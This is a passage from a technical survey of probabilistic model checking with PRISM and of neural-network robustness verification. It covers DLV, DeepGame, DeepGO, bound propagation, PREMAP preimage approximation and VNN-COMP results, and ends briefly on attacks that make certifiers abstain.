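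Symbolic storage can handle very large models. In 2006 Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and a colleague analysed how Bluetooth devices discover each other, using several models with more than 10¹⁰ states each. For a model of that size, an ordinary array with one eight-byte number per state would take up more than 80 gigabytes. The team could compare variants of the protocol's specification and see how much their modelling assumptions affected the results.

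Each model has a fixed size, so a result for a network of ten devices does not prove anything about a network of eleven. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example from 2005, when McIver and Morgan studied a randomised algorithm that lets a network recover from faults. McIver and Morgan conjectured which starting configurations would take longest to recover, and model checking supported the conjecture in the cases they tried. A general proof took other researchers more than ten years.

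### Interval MDPs

The robot's crash probability of 0.02 had to come from somewhere. If it came from a limited number of trials, an engineer might be willing to say only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.04. An interval MDP allows such ranges in place of exact probabilities. With the probability of staying put fixed at 0.5, the command for "slow" becomes:

```
[slow] s=0 -> [0.5,0.5]:(s'=0) + [0.46,0.49]:(s'=1)
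            + [0.01,0.04]:(s'=2);
```

The Bellman equation gains a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′ p(s′) · V(s′)

p can be any distribution that fits the ranges for action a. To find the worst one, the program assigns as much probability as the ranges allow to the successors with the lowest values. For "slow", the probability is then 0.04 for a crash and 0.46 for the goal. The equation becomes x = max(0.9, 0.5x + 0.46), which gives x = 0.92. In the best case, the crash probability is 0.01 and x = 0.98.

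"Slow" is therefore the right choice throughout the range. If c is the crash probability of "slow", a robot that always goes slowly succeeds with probability 1 − 2c, which is above 0.9 when c is below 0.05. The engineer only needs to be sure that c is below 0.05, without measuring it precisely.

PRISM has supported interval MDPs since version 4.8 in July 2023, but only in its explicit engine, so it does not store them symbolically. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* gives the query Pmaxmin=? [F "goal"] for the worst case and Pmaxmax=? [F "goal"] for the best case. In both queries, the first "max" applies to the policy, and the "min" or "max" after it applies to the unknown probabilities.

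The worst case may also be too pessimistic. If a wet floor makes every move riskier, all the robot's crash probabilities rise and fall together, but an interval MDP lets each take its worst value independently. The bound is still safe, but it may be based on a combination of probabilities that could not occur. It also depends on how accurate the ranges are, and Abate and others have shown how to derive them from data.

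### Stochastic games

The minimum in the interval equation selects the least favourable probabilities, as an opponent would. A stochastic game includes opponents or partners explicitly, as players with their own actions. PRISM-games, a separate extension of PRISM that first appeared in 2012, analyses these games.

In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Value iteration changes only slightly, taking the maximum in the states of the player who wants to reach the goal and the minimum in the opponent's states. In a concurrent game, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

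The result can depend on whether the players move in turn or at the same time. Suppose a car and a cyclist meet on a narrow road, and they collide if they pick the same side. If the car picks first, a malicious cyclist will pick the same side and they will collide. If the cyclist picks first, the car can always avoid a collision. If both pick at once, the car's best strategy is to toss a coin, which avoids a collision with probability 0.5 whatever the cyclist does. Concurrent games take more computation to solve than turn-based ones because the program has to work out the best randomised choice in every state and in every round.

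Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *PRISM-games*, introduced the tool with a logic called rPATL. It extends ATL, a logic about what a group of players can enforce, with probabilities and rewards. For the car, one could write:

⟨⟨car⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F passed]

The formula is true if the car has a strategy that gets it past with probability at least 0.5, whatever strategy the cyclist uses. The double brackets can contain several players, who then act as a coalition. The formula is true in the concurrent game, but it would be false with any bound above 0.5.

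Most cyclists also want to avoid a collision. For such cases, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues added properties based on equilibria in *PRISM-games 3.0* in 2020. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the car always takes the left and the cyclist the right, or the reverse, they never collide and neither has a reason to change. If both choose sides by tossing a coin, they collide half the time, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can improve those odds alone. The tool can look for an equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which rules out the coin tosses, but the players still need a way to agree on which side each takes.

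Version 3.2, released in November 2023, added correlated equilibria, in which each player follows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it. It also added fair equilibria, which keep the players' payoffs as close together as possible.

An equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee than the rPATL formula above. The 0.5 holds however the cyclist behaves, even recklessly, but the collision-free equilibrium holds only if the cyclist has the assumed aims and plays the expected part, which is a strong assumption about a stranger. Kwiatkowska's group has since extended concurrent games to players that perceive their surroundings through neural networks.

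### Current versions and the alternative, Storm

PRISM's developers released its latest version, 4.11, on 9 October 2026. According to the PRISM download page, this version adds linear programming for MDPs and discounted rewards, which count less the later they arrive. PRISM-games reached version 3.2.2 in January 2026. Both tools now support UMB, a common file format for exchanging models with other model checkers.

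Storm is the best-known alternative for general use. It can read models in PRISM's language, and in 2018 both programs used value iteration by default, according to *Sound Value Iteration*. PRISM also has an engine for exact arithmetic, which its manual describes as limited to relatively small models. Storm's exact engine solved the deliberately hard model from Hartmanns and colleagues, but they did not test PRISM, so their experiments do not show which program is faster or more accurate. PRISM-games has more complete support for games. Storm could read and build multiplayer games written in PRISM's language but could not yet check them, according to an entry in its *Releases*.

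Because Storm reads PRISM's language, a user can run the same model through both programs. Comparing the results is a good way to catch programming errors in either one, but does little to reveal flaws in a method they share. When Hartmanns and colleagues ran plain value iteration on their hard model at length 20, Storm and a third program, mcsta, both returned a minimum of 0.247 and a maximum of 0.500, while the correct values are one third and two thirds.

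## Measuring how far an image can change before the classifier errs

PRISM works through every state of a model, but an image classifier simply maps each image to a label and has no states to list. Even a tiny ball around an image contains infinitely many other images. From 2016 to 2019, Kwiatkowska's group sought ways to prove results about the whole ball with a finite search, and produced four tools: DLV, SafeCV, DeepGame and DeepGO. Other methods have since overtaken all four, mainly because the computation each search requires grows exponentially with the number of pixels or features it covers.

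### DLV: searching a region layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced DLV (Deep Learning Verification). The user supplies a region around an image where the label should stay the same, and a set of manipulations, which are small changes such as brightening a pixel by a fixed amount. DLV applies manipulations one after another until the image leaves the region, checking the label after each. If such sequences together cover the region and the label never changes, DLV reports that the network is safe for that region and those manipulations.

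That is weaker than plain safety. Suppose a manipulation raises a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 and the label is "4" at both values. The network may still output "9" at 0.55. A manipulation is minimal if checking its two end points is enough to reveal any change of label between them, and DLV's result extends to the whole region only if every manipulation is minimal. Huang and colleagues call this property completeness, because the search then finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. In the terms used earlier, it is soundness, because without minimal manipulations DLV can declare an unsafe region safe.

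They concede that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. Brightness in a digital image usually has only 256 levels, so one-level steps can be used instead without skipping any values. But if 150 pixels can each go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are already more than 10⁷¹ combinations.

DLV therefore also searches the hidden layers, where the classes tend to be easier to tell apart. It starts with a region of values in one layer and moves to the next layer, where it uses finer manipulations. The new region, mapped back to the previous layer, must cover the old region, and some sequence of new manipulations must reproduce each old manipulation. DLV writes these conditions as logical formulas and uses Z3, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a formula with arithmetic can be satisfied), to search for suitable regions and step sizes. Z3 also helps to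 find an image that produces a given set of hidden values, so that a person can look at the adversarial example.

Searching a hidden layer can reveal a label change that a search of the inputs misses. One example is a small network that classifies points as above or below a curve. It has two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and its accuracy is above 99%. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), DLV took steps of 1 in each direction, which gave nine points including the original. All nine had the same label, although the label does change within the region. DLV then searched a region of values for two neurons in the first hidden layer and found a point with the other label, though this search was not guaranteed to find one.

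For larger networks, exact refinement between layers made the steps too small to search, so the group accepted a match within a tolerance. DLV also splits the selected neurons into small groups, called features, and treats these as independent. With 150 neurons in groups of five, the number of combinations falls from about 2¹⁵⁰ to about 30 × 2⁵, or 960. DLV may therefore miss an adversarial example that needs a particular combination of changes across several groups.

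On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, DLV could alter at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. For most images, it found a new label within 100 changes. The largest network tested was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV could alter 20,000 of the 3.2 million values in its second layer. It made the network label one street sign a "bird house" with 6,346 changes and reported another sign safe. The safe result covers changes of a fixed size to 0.6% of the layer's values, so it is closer to a failed attack than to a certificate. Huang and colleagues describe the computation needed for verification as prohibitive for larger images.

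### The maximum safe radius as a two-player game

DLV gives a verdict on one region, which leaves open how close the nearest error is. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, took that distance as the thing to compute. Write N(x) for the label of image x, and let d limit how far to search. The maximum safe radius is then:

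MSR(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d and N(x′) ≠ N(x) }

If no image within distance d gets another label, the convention is to set the value just above d. If d is large enough for a 4 to become a genuine 9, labelling it a 9 also counts as an error.

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) introduced the idea of searching for this distance through a game. Its tool, SafeCV, needs only the network's outputs, not its weights. To guide the search, SafeCV uses SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), an older computer-vision algorithm that finds spots lighter or darker than their surroundings at several scales. Each spot, or keypoint, has a position, a size and a strength. SafeCV places a bell-shaped distribution over every keypoint and weights it by strength, which gives a map of where a change is most likely to matter to a viewer.

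The first player picks a keypoint. The second picks a pixel, usually near that keypoint, and makes it lighter or darker. They repeat this on the altered image until the label changes or the image leaves the ball. The score is the final image's distance from the original. In the basic game both players try to minimise the score, so together they carry out a single search in which each move has two steps.

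Even so, the game is far too large for the value iteration that PRISM uses. Wicker and colleagues put the number of positions at roughly 1,000²⁰ for small images and 50,000¹⁰⁰ for those in ImageNet, the collection on which VGG16 was trained. They used Monte Carlo tree search instead, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each round has four steps:

1. Follow the tree down from the original image, favouring moves that have worked well but sometimes trying neglected ones.
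2. Add the possible next moves to the tree.
3. From each new position, play at random until the game ends.
4. Pass the resulting distance back up to every position on the path.

Each adversarial example the search finds gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, and the best bound never gets worse as the search continues. The user can stop at any time.

The group compared its tools with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's weights to optimise the change. The comparisons used a further distance, L0, which counts how many pixels change and ignores by how much. These are the average counts for MNIST and for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs:

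| Tool | Images | Group's tool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCV | MNIST | 14.1 | 8.5 |
| SafeCV | CIFAR10 | 9 | 5.8 |
| DeepGame | MNIST | 6.11 | 7.07 |
| DeepGame | CIFAR10 | 2.86 | 3.52 |

SafeCV ran for up to a minute on each of 1,000 random images from each dataset. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed clearly fewer changes, though its figures came from Carlini and Wagner's paper and not from the same 1,000 images. On CIFAR10, SafeCV's figure is in channels and the Carlini-Wagner figure is in pixels, which have three channels each. The Carlini-Wagner average of 5.8 pixels could mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 channels, so either attack may have made the smaller change.

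Wu and colleagues tested their tool, DeepGame, more fairly. They ran all the attacks themselves on the first 1,000 test images of each collection, with a limit of ten minutes per image, and counted the pixels changed by every attack. DeepGame did better than Carlini-Wagner on both collections, although another of the group's tools, L0-TRE, did slightly better than DeepGame on CIFAR10, with an average of 2.62 pixels. SafeCV averaged 27.96 pixels on MNIST in this test, about twice its earlier figure, so these averages depend heavily on the network and the settings.

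All of these numbers are averages of upper bounds. DeepGame's theory gives no matching lower bounds because it does not cover L0, where changing a single pixel counts as a distance of 1 however large the change.

### When a finite grid is enough

A lower bound must also hold for images that the search never visits. Wu and colleagues base theirs on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast each label's score can change as the image changes. Suppose the top label leads its nearest rival by 0.3, and both scores have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Over a distance r, the top score can fall by at most 2r and the rival's can rise by at most 2r, so the lead cannot vanish until 4r reaches 0.3, at r = 0.075. A single run of the network is therefore enough to prove that every image less than 0.075 away gets the same label.

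Such a proof is sound, but the radius it certifies may be much smaller than the true one. The two-input network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, described earlier, gives scores of 4 and −9 at the input (1, 0), a margin of 13. The smallest valid Lipschitz constants for its two scores are about 4.47 and 11.40 under the L2 distance. Dividing the margin by their sum, 15.87, certifies a radius of 0.82, although the second label never scores higher than the first at any input.

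To cover a larger ball, one can lay a grid of images over it, with step τ between neighbouring brightness values, and certify a small ball around each grid image. Let D be the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell. In their paper, Wu and colleagues define it for n pixels and the distance Lk as:

D = (n · τᵏ)^(1/k)

This makes D equal to nτ under L1, √n · τ under L2 and τ under L-infinity. Every image in a cell lies within D/2 of some corner. Now suppose that, at every grid image in the ball,

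D ≤ 2g / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the top label and of the rival that makes the sum largest. The theorem then states that the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true maximum safe radius by at most D/2.

With g at 0.3 and both constants at 2, D can be at most 0.15. For two pixels under L2, a step of 0.1 gives a D of 0.141, which is small enough. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so D is 28τ and the step must fall to about 0.005. That is only slightly larger than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. If every pixel may vary by 0.1 in either direction, a grid with a step of 0.005 contains 41⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 1,265 digits.

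Using L-infinity may not avoid this growth. Its D does not depend on the number of pixels, but for 784 pixels the Lipschitz constants can be up to 28 times as large under L-infinity as under L2, which would cancel that advantage. SafeCV's earlier version of the theorem avoided the growth only because of a mistake. It used L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid images, which leave gaps when an image has more than one pixel. With two pixels, for example, the centre of a cell is a distance τ from every corner, so no ball reaches it.

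The condition on g must hold at every grid image in the ball, not just at the original. Because the margin shrinks to zero wherever the label changes, a ball that contains an adversarial example also contains grid images whose margin is too small, however fine the grid, except in borderline cases. The theorem can therefore prove that a ball is safe, but it cannot confirm the distance to an adversarial example that the search has found. One can still approach the true radius from below by certifying larger and larger balls, each with a finer grid than the last.

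DeepGame searches for its lower bound with A*, an algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* continues from the image with the smallest sum of the distance already covered and an estimate of the distance still to go. For the estimate, Wu and colleagues use the certified radius g / (L₁ + L₂), which is 0.075 in the example. This estimate is "admissible", meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining distance, so A* cannot overlook a nearer adversarial example on the grid. Once the search has explored every position up to a certain distance without finding an adversarial example, that distance is a lower bound. For the attack figures in the table, Wu and colleagues deliberately inflated the estimate, which speeds up the search but removes the guarantee.

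For one MNIST image of a 4, the two bounds differed by a factor of more than 200. Monte Carlo tree search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, about the same as switching eight pixels between black and white. A* had established safety only up to 0.012, equivalent to changing one pixel by three brightness levels out of 255. The true radius could be anywhere in between. A single A* round took minutes at first and could take hours once the tree had grown. The gap widened further when Wu and colleagues let the search use more of the image's pixels with the same number of rounds.

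### Feature robustness

DeepGame can also make the players compete. The second player still looks for the nearest adversarial example, but the first now picks features that keep that example as far from the original image as possible. The value of this game is the image's feature robustness.

Wu and colleagues illustrate a simple version with a photograph of a cat, divided into sky, trees, cat and grass. An attacker who can choose pixels anywhere in the image needs to change only two to fool the network, so the maximum safe radius is 2 pixels. Within a single feature, the attacker needs three pixels for the sky or the cat, four for the trees and five for the grass. The feature robustness is the largest of these numbers, 5. An attacker who may change four pixels can therefore fool the network if free to choose them anywhere, but not if confined to the grass.

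The lower bound comes from alpha-beta pruning, a technique from chess programs for skipping moves that cannot affect the result. For a CIFAR10 image of a ship with ten features, after three rounds, the feature robustness was bounded between L2 distances of 0.48 and 1.75. These bounds are much tighter than those for the MNIST digit, though the image is different and each feature contains only some of the pixels.

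Feature robustness is always at least as large as the maximum safe radius, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within one feature, so the measure is more useful for diagnosing a classifier than for judging its safety against attack. In the ship image, the most influential features roughly trace the ship's outline, and in three of the ten features, changing a single colour value was enough to change the label.

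### DeepGO: bounding the output

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses Lipschitz constants without a fixed grid. Its tool, DeepGO, computes the lowest and highest values that a network output can reach over a given set of inputs. If the lowest confidence in the correct label is above 50%, the classifier chooses that label for every input in the set.

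Suppose a single pixel can vary from 0 to 1, and the confidence is 0.9 at 0 and 0.8 at 1, with a Lipschitz constant of 2. The confidence can't fall faster than 2 per unit, so lines descending at that slope from the two ends bound it from below. They meet at 0.525, at a height of −0.15, which is the first lower bound. DeepGO then runs the network at 0.525. If the confidence there is 0.7, new lines descend from that point and the lower bound rises to 0.275. Each evaluation adds a tooth to this sawtooth bound, and DeepGO always evaluates next at the lowest point. It stops when the gap between the bound and the lowest confidence observed is small enough.

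With several pixels, DeepGO nests these searches, so each evaluation for the first pixel requires a complete search over the second, and so on. At ten evaluations per pixel, eight pixels would take 10⁸ runs of the network. DeepGO saves some of this effort by working on the nested searches together, but the problem remains NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change.

The number of neurons matters much less, which was DeepGO's selling point. On six small networks with 100 to 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took about five seconds on average. Reluplex, an SMT-based verifier and then a standard baseline, timed out on four of them. But each network had only two inputs, which is close to the best case for DeepGO.

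Ruan and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 14 by 14 pixels and let only eight pixels vary, each taking any value, while the other 188 stayed fixed. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence was 99.95%, and no change to those eight pixels could lower it below 74.36%, which proves that no such change could alter the label. None of the seven networks they tested was safe in every case. For an image of a 9, changing eight pixels could reduce one network's confidence to 1.8%.

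The weak point is the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' maximum stretch factors gives a valid constant, but the product grows quickly. Ten layers that can each double a distance give a constant of 1,024, even if the whole network never stretches anything that much. With constants of that size, a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of only about 0.00015. To speed up the search, DeepGO can instead estimate the constant by multiplying the steepest slope between the points evaluated so far by a safety factor. If the function has a steeper dip that the search has not reached, this estimate may be too small and the lower bound may be wrong. Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate becomes large enough in the limit, but the program stops after finitely many steps.

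### Video, and the methods that took over

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extends the game to networks that classify short clips. These networks extract features from each frame, then process them in sequence. The first player picks two neighbouring frames, and the second alters the optical flow (the apparent motion of each pixel) between them. A* again computes the lower bound, but a search guided by the network's gradients replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound.

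The radius therefore measures changes in motion instead of brightness. This suits video but complicates the guarantee, because the Lipschitz condition limits the step size in the frames, while the grid consists of optical flows. The relation between the two depends on the algorithm that extracts the flow, and Wu and Kwiatkowska do not establish it. Kwiatkowska's group later applied the maximum safe radius to text.

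The main alternatives to DeepGame appeared within months of it. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), both from other groups, use bound propagation, which encloses all possible outputs layer by layer and so needs no grid search. In a revised version of their paper, Wu and colleagues objected that such methods produce one bound and cannot improve it, whereas DeepGame's two bounds approach the exact radius if the search runs long enough. This was a fair point in theory, but a lower bound of 0.012 after hours of computation was of little practical use. Much of the objection no longer applies to later verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which splits a problem into smaller cases whenever its bounds are too loose and can continue until it reaches a definite result. For networks too large for even these verifiers, randomised smoothing became a common alternative from 2019. It adds random noise to many copies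 of the image and takes a majority vote of their classifications. The resulting certified radius holds with high statistical confidence, but it applies to the voting classifier, not the original network.

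## Bounding all the inputs that lead to a given output

Bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN and DeepPoly, encloses a network's possible outputs without the grids that limited DeepGame. Kwiatkowska's group has since used the same bounds in reverse to find which inputs lead to a required output and what share of an input region they fill.

### One neuron, then a network

Suppose the number h that a ReLU neuron receives lies somewhere between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron simply returns h, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Otherwise the neuron is "unstable", and two straight lines enclose its output:

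αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, so a program can choose whichever value gives the tightest final result.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang apply this to their two-input network, letting x₁ and x₂ each vary from −1 to 1. The neuron z₁ receives x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 2. Its upper line is therefore 2(h + 2)/4, or h/2 + 1, and with α = 0 its lower line is 0. The upper line's error is largest at h = 0, where the neuron returns 0 but the line gives 1. The neuron z₂ receives x₁ − x₂ and has the same two lines.

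The next layer requires a bound on z₁ + 3z₂. Substituting the upper lines gives 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. Using only the ranges of z₁ and z₂, both 0 to 2, would give 8. The lines give a tighter bound because they depend on the inputs, and no input makes both z₁ and z₂ equal 2: z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ only when x₂ is −1. The resulting bounds at the output confirm the earlier result that the second label never scores higher than the first.

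When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the problem. It can cut the input region in two, which narrows the range of h for many neurons at once. It can also split an unstable neuron, treating the inputs that switch it on separately from those that switch it off. The neuron is then exactly linear in each case. For z₁ + 3z₂, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Upper bound |
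|---|---|
| Ranges only | 8 |
| Lines | 7 |
| Lines, input square cut in half | 6.67 |
| Lines, z₂ split | 7 |
| Lines, z₁ split | 6 |

The true maximum is 6, at (1, −1). Splitting z₁ removes the whole error, but splitting z₂ doesn't reduce it, because the upper line for z₂ is already exact at that corner. Branch and bound repeats such splits until it shows that every part is safe or finds an adversarial example. The choice of which neuron to split matters a great deal, since 30 unstable neurons can produce more than a billion cases.

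### PREMAP

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. An exact method can compute it by working through every pattern of neurons switched on and off. Even the two-input network, with four hidden neurons, has 16 such patterns. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, note that computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem.

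Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, therefore enclose the preimage between an inner and an outer approximation. Their example is a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, which reads a position in a square of side 2 and assigns it to one of four parking lots, one in each quarter. It chooses lot 1 when y₁ is at least as large as y₂, y₃ and y₄. PREMAP treats each difference as an extra output and bounds it by linear functions of the position. For example:

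−4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≤ y₁ − y₂ ≤ −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18

Wherever all three lower bounds are at least 0, the network must choose lot 1. These positions form a polygon inside the preimage. Wherever any upper bound is negative, the network cannot choose lot 1, and the remaining positions form a larger polygon around the preimage. The position (0.9, 0.5) belongs to lot 1, but the bounds on y₁ − y₂ there are −0.23 and 3.67, so it falls between the two polygons. At (1.3, 0.5) the upper bound is −1.22, which rules out lot 1.

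With more inputs, the polygons become polytopes, their higher-dimensional counterparts. A single polytope usually fits badly, so PREMAP refines the result in a loop:

1. It picks the subregion with the largest difference in volume between the preimage and its approximation, estimating both volumes from random points.
2. It cuts that subregion in two. For an input cut, it tries halving the range of each input in turn and keeps the cut that gives the best total volume. For a neuron cut, it picks the unstable neuron that divides the random points most evenly.
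3. It computes a new polytope for each part and adjusts the slopes α by gradient descent to improve the fit.
4. It stops when the estimated volume reaches a target or the loop reaches its limit.

The result is a set of non-overlapping polytopes. The user can stop early and still have a valid, if looser, approximation. Input cuts work well for controllers with few inputs, but halving the range of each of d inputs once gives 2ᵈ pieces, so networks that take images need neuron cuts.

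Zhang and colleagues report that the new rule for input cuts reached the same precision as their earlier version in 49.7% of the time, on average. Including the neuron cuts in the optimisation improved precision by up to 58.6% on a handwritten-digit task.

### The faster version

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) introduced PREMAP2 in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. Its main change is to favour neurons whose lines are loosest and affect the output most, rather than those that divide the points evenly. This is the property that made z₁ a better choice than z₂. PREMAP2 also draws new random points when a subregion has too few left, and skips the time-consuming optimisation for parts that cannot improve the result.

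They tested both versions on five small controllers, with a limit of ten minutes. The table gives the share of the preimage that the inner approximation covered:

| Task | Target | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 90% | 91.5% in 0.94 s | 100% in 0.21 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90% | 90.5% in 3.85 s | 96.4% in 0.80 s |
| Lunar lander | 75% | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
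| Pole balancing | 75% | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
| Formation flight | 75% | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

The speedup was at least tenfold on the lunar lander and pole balancing but between four and five times on the two easiest tasks, although Björklund and colleagues describe it as at least tenfold on control tasks. They also made both versions split on neurons. Splitting on inputs may work better for pole balancing and formation flight, so PREMAP's results here are probably not its best.

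Björklund and colleagues also asked which colourings of a small patch, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, leave the label of a 32 by 32 pixel traffic sign image unchanged. For a fully connected network, PREMAP reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 50% of cases and PREMAP2 in 85%. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the figures were 36% and 70%. The original PREMAP could not process convolutional networks, so they adapted it for the comparison. The convolutional network is harder to analyse despite having fewer parameters, because its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons that may be unstable.

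### What a share adds

A yes-or-no verifier returns the same answer for a region with one adversarial example as for a region where the network is always wrong. A quantitative property instead sets a minimum share of the region where the network must be right. For parking lot 1, Zhang and colleagues require that the network choose the right lot for at least 90% of the area. The inner polytopes can prove this, and the gaps between them show where failures may be.

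Every point in an inner polytope provably leads to the required output, regardless of which points were sampled. The share is less certain because it depends on the polytopes' volumes, and computing those exactly takes a lot of computation. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that their sampled volumes are not exact, so PREMAP2 adds confidence intervals. With 2,000 random points, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

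The safe share of the volume can also differ from the probability of success, because inputs may not be uniformly distributed. If 90% of the parking lot is safe but most cars enter through the other 10%, most cars get the wrong answer. Even when no position is more than three times as likely as under a uniform distribution, a 10% unsafe area can mean failures up to 30% of the time. The mismatch is worse for image patches, since a uniformly random patch looks like television static, not graffiti. An attacker would pick a patch from the unsafe part, so a high safe share offers little protection against deliberate attacks.

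PREMAP2 lets the user give each random point x a weight w(x) that reflects how likely or important it is. The share becomes the total weight of the safe points divided by the total weight of all points. If a few points carry most of the weight, the estimate is unreliable, which the effective sample size reveals:

n_eff = (Σ w(x))² / Σ w(x)²

If ten points in a thousand have weight 1 and the others 0, the effective sample size is ten.

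Björklund and colleagues applied weights from a model of the population to a network that predicts high incomes from five variables, not including sex. The effective sample size was about 4% of the points for women and 7% for men. On average, the bounds put the share predicted to have a high income at 51.1–53.2% for women and 66.9–68.5% for men. They conclude that the difference between men and women always exceeds the permitted 15 percentage points. The average bounds do not establish this, because they allow any difference from 13.7 to 17.4 points. The answer also depends on the population model, which the verifier takes as given.

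Marzari and colleagues give up the proof to get simpler results. Their method trains decision trees to propose boxes of inputs, then draws n = ln δ / ln R random points from a box and accepts it if all of them give the required output. With R = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this takes 688 points and gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of the box's volume leads to that output. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar search to find where a learned safety certificate fails and retrain it there, but leaves the final proof to a conventional verifier. Kwiatkowska's group also uses preimages of perception networks to analyse games.

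### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best measure of how far yes-or-no verification has come. The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, eleven teams took part and there were 24 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

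The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Huan Zhang, a co-author of PREMAP, leads its team with a student. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 safe and finding counterexamples for 1,182. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
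| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Ten years earlier, DLV could check only fixed changes to 0.6% of the values in one layer of VGG16. The 2026 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, but there are only 18 of them, and changing one pixel probably leaves most neurons stable.

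The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, and their designers had already cut the number of layers to make them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN still failed in 77 cases, even though each brightness value could change by at most one level in 255. Straight lines bound some transformer operations less tightly than they bound ReLU. Large language models are also transformers, and are vastly larger. For the traffic signs, the tools solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and proved no sign safe.

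The percentages need careful interpretation because the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that simple bound propagation could already solve. They also removed transformer problems with known adversarial examples, so an unsound tool could report every remaining transformer problem as safe without its errors being detected. The tool ACT reported all 200 transformer problems as safe. Those results may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

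A method that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains ten for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require a separately checkable proof for every "safe" verdict.

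Graph neural networks pose a different problem of scale. They classify each node of a graph, such as an account in a payment network, using data from its neighbours. An attacker can change the links as well as the data. If there are 20 links nearby, an attacker who can delete up to three has 1,351 possible graphs to choose from, and one who can delete up to ten has 616,666. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska have developed an exact method that uses constraint solving to avoid checking each graph separately.

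### Attacks on certifiers and on training data

A system can run a certifier while it operates and act only on certified answers. If the certifier returns "unknown", the system abstains and hands over to a fallback, such as a human operator. This is safe as long as abstentions are rare, but an attacker may be able to cause them, and could then stop a car that is designed to stop whenever it abstains. Moving an image close to the boundary between two labels is enough to cause an abstention, even if the label stays correct. An attacker who can tamper with the training data could also make the network's answers impossible to certify whenever a certain pattern appears.

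Tobias Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz studied such attacks in *Uncertify*, which CORDIS lists as a 2021 technical report, and in a later version published in 2023. The attacks exploit the gap between "not proved safe" and "unsafe" without making a certificate false, so tighter bounds help only where the network is robust.

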